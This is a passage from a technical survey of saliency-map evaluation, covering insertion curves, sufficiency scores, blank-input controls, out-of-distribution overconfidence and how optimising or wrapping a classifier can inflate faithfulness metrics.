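ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so a default based on class frequencies would give each a probability of about 0.001. A fragment that pushed the network towards that default would lower its confidence. If no other effect were involved, the blank canvas could explain rises in confidence on datasets with unequal class sizes, but hardly any on ImageNet. However, Kang and colleagues did not test images with large blacked-out areas, and a particular network may favour some classes on a particular fill for other reasons.

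The control is to run the network on the fill alone and record its confidence in the class being tested. If the full image gives 0.70, the fragment 0.75 and the fill alone 0.72, the fragment has added only 0.03 to the network's default confidence. If the fill alone gives 0.001, that default does not explain the 0.75. For a black or grey fill, one run gives the default confidence for every class. A blurred fill needs a separate run for each image, and the blur still contains some of the image.

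Comparing against a uniform canvas doesn't control for the edges and shape that a fragment introduces. The model could therefore be more confident on the fragment than on the blank canvas even if the fragment contains no real evidence for the class.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, use a blank image in a related way. They give each masked image a familiarity score, which is 1 for the original image and 0 for a fully grey one, and multiply the network's confidence by it. Every class therefore scores 0 on the fully grey image. But the multiplier is the same for every class, so if the grey in a partly masked image raises the network's confidence in one class relative to the others, that class keeps its advantage.

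### Confidence far from the training data

A network may also be highly confident on an unfamiliar input without falling back on any default. The best-known theoretical result on this is in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

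Take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are only finitely many regions, the scaled input eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region, the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. If class $k$ has the largest $v_k\cdot x$, its probability is

$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}e^{\alpha (v_l-v_k)\cdot x+a_l-a_k}}$$

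As $\alpha$ grows, every exponent in the sum tends to minus infinity, so $p_k$ approaches 1. This holds for almost any starting input, provided no two classes have identical $v$ in the region.

The theorem does not cover isolation tests, for two reasons. Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale an image up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say the theorem "does not directly apply" to images. Dimming also scales the image down, not up. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the logits approach those of a black image, for which the network gives its default answer.

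Their experiments are more relevant than the theorem. They trained networks on four datasets and recorded the average confidence in the top class, first on ordinary test images and then on smoothed noise:

| Training data | Test images | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 0.463 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.949 | 0.825 |
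| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.751 | 0.614 |

Confidence on noise was far too high, given that noise belongs to no class, but in all four cases it was lower than confidence on real images. This is compatible with the drift that Kang and colleagues found, if that drift is often incomplete.

Hein and colleagues also scaled up random noise until the networks were 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. At least 98.7% of these images still had a confidence above 95%. So extreme confidence is possible within the range of valid images, but these images were very bright. For the SVHN network, the median scaling factor was 28.1, at which clipping would set about 96% of uniformly random pixel values to the maximum.

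More recent work has also found extreme confidence on nearly black images. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) start from a black canvas and change one colour value of one random pixel at a time, keeping a change only if it raises the network's confidence in a chosen class. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence over ImageNet's 1,000 classes was 98.02% for ResNet-50, with 1.25% of the pixels changed, and 99.61% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with 3.62% changed. The researchers then retrained both networks with such images as an additional class, but the same search still reached medians above 99% with three times as many tries.

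These specks on black look more like an isolation test than scaled-up noise does, but unlike an ordinary fragment, they come from a long search for high confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) shows how much such a search can matter. Across 14 models, confidence separated familiar images from house-number photographs with a score of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen familiar image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen house-number photograph 89% of the time. The score fell to between 0.37 and 0.02 when clean images were compared with images an attacker had slightly altered to make a wrong class more likely. Confidence was usually higher on the altered images, and the score depended on how large the alterations were.

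However, inputs that weren't found by deliberate search can still mislead a model. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) finds that standard models still have a long tail of overconfident predictions on inputs clearly unlike their training data. Kang and colleagues report an exception to their own finding in a network that estimates age from faces. When they added speckled noise, its predictions rose instead of drifting to the average age, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The hard edge of a mask could similarly resemble a feature of some class.

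How suspicious a rise in confidence is therefore depends partly on how the map was made. Grad-CAM computes its map without trying out fragments. Opti-CAM searches for a high logit, so some of the confidence it finds may be the kind SPOOF produces. But it has much less freedom than SPOOF because it can only dim existing pixels through a smooth, coarse mask.

### Starting confidence

How often and how far confidence rises also depends on its starting value. If the model's confidence on the full image is 0.99, it can gain at most 0.01. Doubling the odds of a class raises its confidence from 0.50 to 0.67, but only from 0.99 to 0.995.

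Many classifiers leave even less room for confidence to rise. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that the median top-class probability of its CIFAR-10 network exceeds 0.99999. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the top class leads a single rival by about 17 logits, and masking can't raise it further.

Increase in Confidence would count even a tiny gain at 0.99, but an image at that level has strong evidence for its class and little for any other, so masking is more likely to lower the confidence than raise it. An image at 0.40 usually has strong evidence for at least one other class, and the mask may raise the confidence by removing it. A saliency method could therefore score worse on a better-trained network without its maps being less accurate. Comparing methods on the same network and images avoids this problem, and sorting the results by starting confidence would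 show whether the rises come mainly from images the network was unsure about. Differences between logits also help, because they keep growing after the probability has levelled off.

### Moving the region into another photograph

All these problems arise from reading confidence on a stripped image. An alternative is to paste the highlighted region into other natural photographs, as Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) did in *Where do Models go Wrong?*

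They studied a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 misclassified as "killer whale". Their method finds the filters inside the network most responsible for the mistake, then highlights the pixels that most affect those filters, which in this case showed a seal and a boat. Masking the seal lowered the probability of "killer whale" but did not correct the mistake. Masking all the most salient areas did correct it. The researchers also separately masked a person and a patch of water, which the method had not highlighted, and confidence in "killer whale" rose both times. This was only a partial isolation test, since most of the photograph remained, and any of the causes above could have caused the rise.

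They then pasted the seal and boat into 40 other photographs of great white sharks, all of which the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

Unlike isolation, this transplant uses no blank canvas, so the network's default answer is not an issue. The pasted edges are unnatural, but most of each image is an ordinary photograph. The ceiling matters little, because "killer whale" presumably started with a low probability in photographs that the network recognised as sharks. The probability rose in 39 of 40 cases, so the effect does not depend on one particular background.

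The average rise is small, though. The region raises the network's confidence in "killer whale" but is far from enough to produce that answer in a new setting. Levin and colleagues suggest that the network associates the class with a combination of sea creatures and man-made structures, and killer whales in ImageNet do often appear near such structures.

If the pasted region covered part of a shark or made it harder for the model to recognize, softmax would also shift probability from "great white shark" to other classes, including "killer whale". The paper reports no logits and no comparison with an irrelevant patch of the same size, such as one of water, so we can't tell how much of the 3.75% is specific to the seal and boat.

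A larger masking experiment, on misclassified ImageNet photographs, did include a random control. Masking the most salient pixels outside the box around the target object significantly raised average confidence in the correct class and lowered it in the wrong class. Masking the same number of random pixels outside the box had no significant effect on either. This makes it unlikely that masking alone caused the rise, and fits the explanation that a rival class had lost its evidence. The control is imperfect if the salient pixels formed clumps, as the seal and boat did, because scattered random pixels would rarely hide a whole object.

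## Revealing the input step by step

In most of the tests so far, researchers measure confidence at a single setting, so they have to choose how much of the input to keep, and no single amount suits every image. They can avoid this choice by revealing the input gradually, in the order the saliency map gives, and recording the confidence at every step.

### The insertion curve

The standard version for images comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*:

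1. Rank the pixels by their saliency scores, highest first.
2. Blur the whole image heavily and record the network's confidence in the class, $h_0$.
3. Restore the next batch of pixels to their original values and record the confidence again.
4. Repeat until the image is complete, after $n$ steps.
5. Plot confidence against the share of pixels revealed and take the area under the curve.

With equal steps and straight lines between the points, the area is

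$$\text{insertion area}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{h_0+h_n}{2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}h_i\right)$$

A larger area is better. (The printed pseudocode uses the full image in step 2, which is evidently a slip.)

Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.80 on a photograph and 0.10 on its blurred copy. Three saliency maps reveal the pixels in different orders:

| Map | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
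| Steady | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Late | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Early | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

For the steady map, the two end points average 0.45 and the four values between them add up to 3.05, so the area is (0.45 + 3.05)/5, or 0.70. The late map ranks useful pixels near the bottom and scores much lower.

The steady and early maps tie, although a test that kept 20% of the pixels would clearly score the early one higher. The steady map catches up later, partly by raising confidence above its value on the full image. Real curves also cross, as in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), which reveals pixels on a canvas of noise generated for each image. There, a map made by occlusion started with the steeper curve, lost its lead, and regained it once about 60% of the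 pixels had been revealed.

Some ways of rescaling the curve break the tie. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) divides the area by the confidence on the full image, so both maps still score 0.875. *FRInGe* (2026) sets the confidence on the blurred image to 0 and on the full image to 1, then clips anything outside that range. The early map then scores 0.86 and the steady map 0.81, because clipping discards any rise above the full image's confidence. The *FRInGe* method is the better choice for testing whether the revealed pixels preserve the prediction.

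Insertion curves need some rescaling before they can be used to compare networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that the curves are not directly comparable when the networks' confidence is calibrated differently, meaning that the same probability corresponds to different rates of being correct.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas because a plain one can create false evidence. They warn that if the revealed region is oval, the network may classify it as a balloon. Blurring avoids most of the hard edges. It also gave every method they tried a higher score, but that isn't a reason to prefer it, because a blurred photograph still contains some of the evidence.

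The RISE paper used the curve to evaluate its own saliency method, also called RISE. The method covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those under which the network stays confident. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RISE had an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.694 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. The result is unsurprising, because a map built from isolation tests on random fragments should do well on another isolation test.

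The comparison also lacks a baseline that reveals pixels in random order. In the sign-language study, a random order reached more than three quarters of Grad-CAM++'s insertion score, so a large part of the score can come from restoring the image in any order.

### Sufficiency scores for text

Text needs no canvas, because researchers can delete the other words. *ERASER* defines the sufficiency score of a kept passage $r$ from a text $x$ as

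$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

where $m(\cdot)_j$ is the model's confidence in class $j$, the one it predicted on the full text. Lower is better. If a method scores every token instead of selecting a passage, the benchmark can keep as many tokens as human annotators highlighted on average. Alternatively, it averages the score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

Suppose the confidence is 0.60 on the full text and 0.50, 0.58, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.65 on those five shares. Subtracting each of the five from 0.60 gives 0.10, 0.02, −0.10, −0.12 and −0.05, which average −0.03. A negative score means only that confidence was higher, on average, on the kept words than on the full text. The calculation is equivalent to reading an insertion curve at five points, four of them at 20% or below, and subtracting the mean of those readings from the confidence on the full text.

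Unlike in Average Drop, rises in confidence can cancel falls in this score. If confidence falls by 0.30 on half the texts and rises by 0.30 on the other half, the average is zero, which looks like a perfect score.

Several of the published baseline scores are negative. "Performance" in the table is the model's accuracy for CoS-E and, for the other datasets, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The attention method scores tokens by the weights the model uses to combine them.

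| Dataset | Performance | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.429 | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.471 | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.487 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.655 | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.870 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
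| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.960 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| Movies (film reviews) | 0.970 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |

On Evidence Inference, the model was more confident on average when given random tokens than when given the full article, and random tokens scored slightly better than attention. A negative sufficiency score is therefore evidence for a saliency map only if it beats the score for random tokens. LIME beats random tokens on all seven datasets, which is decent evidence that its rankings contain real information. Attention scores worse than random tokens on three of the datasets and ties with them on FEVER.

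The negative scores all come from models with a performance of 0.655 or less. Perhaps those models were unsure of their predictions on the full text, which would leave their confidence more room to rise. But the CoS-E model was also weak and had no negative scores. Input length matters too, because 1% of an average Evidence Inference article (4,761 tokens) is a paragraph, while 1% of an average e-SNLI input (16 tokens) is less than one word.

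Faithfulness scores disagree on whether a rise in confidence should count in a map's favour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight of these scores in a common form to find where they differ. Sufficiency and insertion area both reward high confidence on the kept part. A third score, PGU, alters the features outside the highest-ranked set and penalises any change in the output, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.72 is penalised as much as a fall to 0.48.

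Shanklin and colleagues argue that each of these scores tests a different claim about the model, so they can't be ranked as measurements of one quantity. Highlighting a passage leaves that claim unstated, so they think whoever picks a score has to justify it by what people will use the explanation for. That seems right, and for someone who wants to know whether the passage accounts for the original prediction, it favours PGU's treatment of rises or at least FRInGe's clipping.

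### Measuring from the empty input

A model may also be confident when its input is empty. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found this with a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators had highlighted any personal attacks. A harmless comment such as "makes sense. have a good one." contains nothing to highlight, so the human explanation is empty. The model predicts "no attack" for an empty text anyway, so the empty explanation scores 0.971 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

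Their remedy builds the blank-input control into the score. Let $p$ be the confidence on the full text, $q$ on the kept words and $e$ on an empty text. Their scale runs the opposite way from ERASER's, with higher values better, and counts a rise as no change:

$$\text{Suff}=1-\max(0,\,p-q)$$

They then subtract the score of the empty text and divide by the largest improvement possible over it. When $e$ is below $p$, this simplifies to

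$$\text{NormSuff}=\frac{q-e}{p-e}$$

with the result clipped to lie between 0 and 1. If $p$ is 0.90, $q$ is 0.70 and $e$ is 0.50, Suff is 0.80 but NormSuff is 0.50, since the kept words recover half of what the full text adds. This is FRInGe's rescaling applied to a single point. On the Wikipedia comments, it sharply lowered the scores for "no attack".

The formula divides by zero when the model is at least as confident on an empty text as on the full one. The model's default answer matters most for these predictions, so they should be reported separately.

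Carton and colleagues also found that, on five of six datasets, human-highlighted passages were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tried, than for logistic regression or random forests. The annotators were partly at fault. In one fact-checking example, the highlighted passage omitted the title of the album that the claim was about, and its sufficiency was 0.005.

They also ran the procedure in reverse, deleting random words from a highlighted passage and tracking the score. A score that stays high suggests that the words repeat each other's evidence, while an early drop suggests that they work only in combination. This helps distinguish the "either patch suffices" model from the "both are needed" model. The three tasks with a single text showed more repetition, and the three that pair a document with a question or claim showed more dependence.

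### Models that answer in sentences

A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes a reply, so it has no single class whose confidence can be tracked. *Saliency-R1* instead takes the model's answer on the full image and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer when the image is only partly revealed. It does this by averaging the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the image and the preceding text.

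Much of a sentence is predictable without looking at the picture, so the scale runs from 0 for the blank image to 100 for the full image. If the average is −1.2 for the blank image, −0.2 for the full one and −0.7 for a partial one, the partial image scores 50. A partial image with an average of −1.3 scores −10. A negative value here counts against the map, because it means that the answer was less probable with some of the picture than with none. A negative sufficiency score, by contrast, counts in the map's favor.

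The tests used 1,000 images per dataset and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. Three of the seven methods are enough to show the pattern on the OpenPSG dataset:

| Method | 5% revealed | 15% revealed | 30% revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1 | −2.71 | 9.18 | 35.87 |
| ATTN-LRP | −11.77 | 3.93 | 39.66 |
| Grad-CAM | −7.12 | −2.33 | 16.10 |

With 5% of the image revealed, all seven methods scored below zero. ATTN-LRP, which traces the output back through the network's attention layers, was the worst at 5% and the best at 30%, so a paper that reported only one of these shares would have determined the winner by its choice of share. Clipping scores at zero, as both FRInGe and Carton and colleagues do, would have hidden the fact that some scores were lower than the blank image's.

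One possible reason for those scores is that a few visible patches on a blank image mislead the model more than a completely blank image does. The model may describe the patches or treat the image as damaged, and either would make the original answer less likely.

### Unfamiliar images, and a score that ignores scores

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, looked for direct evidence that partly revealed images are unfamiliar to the network. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species and recorded its internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits, for 500 ordinary test photographs and for every stage of the insertion and deletion tests on 100 images. They then plotted these representations in two dimensions with UMAP, which places similar ones close together.

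The ordinary photographs formed a cluster in the plot, and the altered images lay outside it. Blacking out only 40% of an image was enough to move its representation far from the cluster. Blurring also moved images out of the cluster, though apparently less far, which supports RISE's use of a blurred canvas. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, but this one does show that the network represents the altered images differently from ordinary photographs. It doesn't show that the network's confidence on them is wrong.

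Gomez and colleagues also criticize the test for using a saliency map only to rank the pixels, ignoring the saliency values themselves. They altered one map so that its bright area shrank to a small spot while the ranking stayed the same. A person would read the two maps very differently, but the areas under their insertion curves were identical.

This complicates a dispute over which maps score well on the test. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that insertion gives higher scores to spread-out maps, because they bring in useful secondary details. It prefers deletion, partly because deletion starts from the real image. *Keeping Parts Honest* argues that both tests give higher scores to maps concentrated on the few most sensitive pixels. Only the ranking of pixels affects the score, so neither claim can be about brightness as such. Coarse maps reveal whole chunks of an object at once,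 while fine ones can pick out isolated pixels. Which works better presumably depends on the network and the canvas.

Gomez and colleagues propose Insertion Correlation to take the saliency scores into account. It reveals the image as before, but computes the linear correlation between the saliency scores $s_k$ of the newly revealed areas and the changes in confidence they cause, $v_k=c_{k+1}-c_k$.

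The steady map's five changes were 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, −0.05 and −0.05. If its saliency scores were 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.99. If the scores were 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10, the ranking and the area under the curve stay the same, but the correlation drops to 0.54 because four areas with very different changes have nearly equal scores.

Gomez and colleagues applied this to eleven saliency methods and self-explaining networks and found correlations from −0.12 to 0.04 for insertion, compared with 0.10 to 0.57 for the equivalent deletion score. They conclude that the saliency scores correlate with the effect on confidence during insertion no better than random numbers would, and add that the methods were not designed to do so.

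Another reason not to hold those numbers against the maps is that the change in confidence from revealing a patch depends on what is already visible. In the "either patch suffices" model, a correct map gives both patches the same high score, but whichever is revealed first produces the entire rise in confidence and the other produces none. Insertion Correlation would penalize the map for this difference. It also relies on the same out-of-distribution images as the insertion curve, as the researchers acknowledge.

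### How the set-up changed the verdict on breast scans

The September 2026 breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the details of the test matter. They divided scans into patches, removed or restored the patches in 5% steps, and compared seven saliency methods on 116 test scans. They varied the fill for missing patches and whether the maps were class-specific. They did not vary patch size or whether the test follows the predicted or the true class, but they list both among the choices known to affect results.

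The comparison of fills used the deletion test, where a lower area under the confidence curve is better. Attention masking drops a patch from the transformer's calculations without replacing it, so it is not strictly a fill.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
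| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

With black patches, a random order did about as well as any of the maps and slightly better than HiResCAM, but it was clearly the worst with attention masking. The black-patch results are all near 1/3, about what a network would average over three classes if it ignored the scan. A few black patches anywhere in the scan may have been enough to stop the network from using the rest.

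The choice of class had a comparable effect. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, while some attention-based maps are the same for every class. To make the methods comparable, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes, ignoring the direction of the gradients. On the insertion test with attention masking, this lowered Grad-CAM's area from 0.637, the best score among the class-specific methods, to 0.528, the worst among the class-agnostic ones. Revealing the input in random order scored 0.505.

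Some of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from being given the class to look for. The margins of error were roughly ±0.03 to ±0.04, so the order among the class-agnostic methods means little, but Grad-CAM's drop was much larger than that.

### When the score becomes the target

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use a method called Ra-NEM to optimise saliency maps directly for a larger insertion area. This area is in effect the classifier's average confidence over all the shares of the input revealed, so raising confidence at randomly chosen shares increases it.

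One method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to turn the classifier's internal features into a saliency map. Each training step keeps the $k$ pixels the map ranks highest, for a random $k$, fills the rest with blur, black or noise, and updates the second network to raise the classifier's confidence in its original answer.

Møller and colleagues score maps by insertion area minus deletion area. Averaged over four ImageNet classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494 and RISE 0.422. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Direct optimisation evidently doesn't guarantee the best score, perhaps because Ra-NEM predicts a map for each new image without testing it on that image. Ra-NEM takes about 0.004 seconds per image, compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE.

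For any insertion curve, even a perfect optimiser can find a single ranking that is best at every share only if the best $n$ pixels are always among the best $n+1$. Suppose patch A gives the highest confidence alone, but B and C together beat any pair that includes A. A ranking that starts with A then misses the best pair. Møller and colleagues concede that real models probably violate this condition.

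Changing the classifier can also produce a high score. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrap a text model with a detector that recognises whether the input is a full text, only the highlighted words or only the remaining words. The wrapper passes full texts to the original model, but returns a confidence of 1 for the highlighted words and 0 for the remaining words. The explanations then score as near-perfect on the benchmark, although the highlighted words and the model's predictions on full texts are the same as before.

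With LIME on BoolQ, the wrapper improved the sufficiency score from −0.08 to −0.26 (lower is better) and ERASER's occlusion score from 0.09 to 0.73 (higher is better). Sufficiency had less room to improve on film reviews because the unwrapped model was already 85.8% confident on the highlighted words alone.

Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) trains the classifier so that its explanations score well on insertion and deletion. A better score could then mean that the explanations have improved, or that the classifier has learned to respond to partly revealed images in a way that raises the score.

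Ra-NEM doesn't change the classifier, so its scores describe how that classifier responds to those fragments. The same is true of SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, which optimises maps for sufficiency and has the highest insertion areas in their comparison. They call this a direct consequence of the objective. But as SPOOF showed, a search for high confidence can find patterns that work for reasons unrelated to the original image. The insertion area is still evidence that the optimisation worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the map explains the prediction. It also can't fairly rank a map optimised for the test against one that wasn't.

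Møller and colleagues defend their target by arguing that researchers widely accept it, and that random shares and three different fills make it hard to exploit the details of any one test. They also report that Ra-NEM's maps changed little when they added slight noise to the image, but almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights. The second result rules out a map that merely outlines objects, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because randomising the weights also scrambles the features that the second network uses to produce its map.

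On ResNet-50, blacking out 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the prediction, compared with 24.2% in RISE's order. This is a different score, but it still comes from a deletion test with a fill used in training. The paper's comparison of fills was also a deletion test, and Ra-NEM beat RISE under noise, black and blur, the three fills it had trained on.

A map that does well on such scores isn't necessarily useful to people either. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods in an experiment with 166 participants. Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges, had the best mathematical scores, but Grad-CAM most improved participants' ability to judge the classifier.

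A stronger check of Ra-NEM's faithfulness would use a test that its training never approximated. The researchers could paste its top-ranked regions into other photographs, as Levin and colleagues did with the seal and boat, or run it on images with planted evidence, where the pixels that matter are known in advance.

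## Searching for the smallest fragment that keeps the prediction

Ra-NEM produces a saliency map, and the insertion test reads its fragments off that map. An older approach searches for the fragment directly. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe a "preservation game", in which a computer looks for the smallest part of an image that keeps the network's score for a class:

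$$m^*=\arg\min_m\;\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1-f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The mask $m$ gives every pixel a value from 0 (replace it with the fill) to 1 (keep it), $\Phi(x;m)$ is the masked image, and $f_c$ is the confidence in class $c$. The term $\lVert m\rVert_1$ adds up the mask's values, so $\lambda$ is the penalty for each pixel kept. With $\lambda = 0.001$, keeping another 100 pixels is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.1 to the confidence. The formula has no term that stops the search once the confidence on the masked image matches that on the full image.

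Fong and Vedaldi mostly searched for the smallest part to remove, rather than the smallest part to keep, and found that an unconstrained search exploits the network's quirks. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp shapes in the sky but left the pole it was supposed to delete. Both stopped the network from recognising the object. To prevent this, they used a coarse mask, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search so that it could not depend on exact alignment.

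The coefficient $\lambda$ has no natural value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), which introduced Extremal Perturbation, removes $\lambda$ by fixing the mask's area and finding the smooth mask of that size that gives the highest score. The method then picks the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score.

### Removing one feature at a time

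Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search over individual pixels or words. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$ when the average value of each feature replaces all the others. Backward selection finds one as follows:

1. Start with every feature visible.
2. Try masking each visible feature in turn, and record the confidence each time.
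3. Mask for good the feature whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing is visible.
5. Restore the features in reverse order, last removed first, until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

The restored features form the subset. The algorithm doesn't stop when confidence first drops below $\tau$, because removing more features can raise it again. It guarantees that removing any single feature from the subset would push confidence below $\tau$, but it may miss a smaller subset that also meets the threshold.

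To find further subsets, the algorithm masks the first one and searches the remaining features, repeating this until the remaining features alone no longer reach $\tau$. This distinguishes the two patch models, which was not possible with a single isolation test. With $\tau = 0.8$, the "either patch suffices" model yields two subsets, A and B, while the "both are needed" model yields one subset containing both patches. The method also partly controls for the network's default answer, since it returns no subset if the fully masked input already reaches $\tau$.

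The cost grows with the square of the number of features. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels and needs 524,800 runs of the network. An ImageNet photograph at 299 × 299 pixels would need about 4 billion. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, therefore replace the trial removals with a gradient. Their Batched Gradient SIS uses a mask $M$ in which 1 means hidden, and computes

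$$\nabla_M f\big(x\odot(1-M)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. This estimates, for all pixels at once, how the confidence would change if each became slightly more hidden. The algorithm hides the 100 pixels with the highest values, recomputes the gradient and repeats, so one photograph needs about 900 gradient calculations. The restoration step still reads the real confidence. Any fragment it returns is therefore sufficient, though possibly larger than necessary.

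### Full accuracy from 5% of the pixels

Carter and colleagues ran the original algorithm on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the average subset that kept this confidence covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels.

They then kept 5% of every test image, about 51 pixels, using the pixels that backward selection had removed last:

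| Network | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, selected 5% | Accuracy, random 5% | Mean rise in confidence, selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% | 0.035 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% | 0.016 |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% | 0.012 |

The match between the first two columns is not very surprising. The search is meant to preserve the network's own prediction, right or wrong, so whenever it succeeds it also preserves the network's accuracy. The 92.48% shows that 51 pixels were nearly always enough for the search to succeed.

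The search also helped produce the rises, because at every step it kept the confidence as high as it could. The rises were also uneven. ResNet20 was already at least 99% confident on 7,829 of the 10,000 test images, so its confidence on each of those could rise by at most 0.01. For the average rise to be 0.035, confidence on the remaining images must have risen by about 0.12 or more on average.

Accuracy on the random fragments is 10%, which shows that the choice of pixels matters. A network would also score 10% by giving every image the same answer, so a default answer cannot explain the accuracy on the selected pixels. But random pixels are a weak control for a search through a vast number of fragments. A fairer control would run the same search for a class the network had not predicted.

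Four people also tried to classify fragments of 100 images that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence. They scored 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%, compared with about 94% for people on full images. The fragments seem close to meaningless to people, but the participants struggled even with half the pixels, so some of their difficulty probably came from reading scattered dots, regardless of what the dots showed.

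Carter and colleagues call this failing overinterpretation, in which a network finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to people. They found it on ImageNet too, where Inception v3, a convolutional network, needed an average of 9.1% of the image to be 90% confident. In a photograph of a pizza, the fragment lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and in one of a traffic light, it lay in the sky. The search often discarded the most salient pixels first, so a sufficient fragment can contradict a saliency map of the same prediction.

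The ImageNet fragments clustered along the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on backgrounds. The search may also have contributed. ResNet20's CIFAR-10 fragments had gathered along the bottom edge, apparently because the algorithm broke ties in a fixed order, and random tie-breaking moved them towards the centre. The gradient version also produced fragments concentrated near the edges on CIFAR-10. The researchers reply that every fragment is sufficient, whichever algorithm found it. That is true, but a fragment's location shows only where sufficient evidence can be found. The network may use something else when it is given the whole photograph.

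### Real signals or one network's quirks

The fragments might be small because the networks are overconfident, so Carter and colleagues recalibrated the networks by dividing the logits by a constant chosen to match confidence to accuracy. The average fragment grew only from 2.36% to 2.94% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.53% to 3.54% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew from 2.18% to 8.26%, but that result is hard to interpret because the number of images reaching 99% confidence fell from 9,048 to 23.

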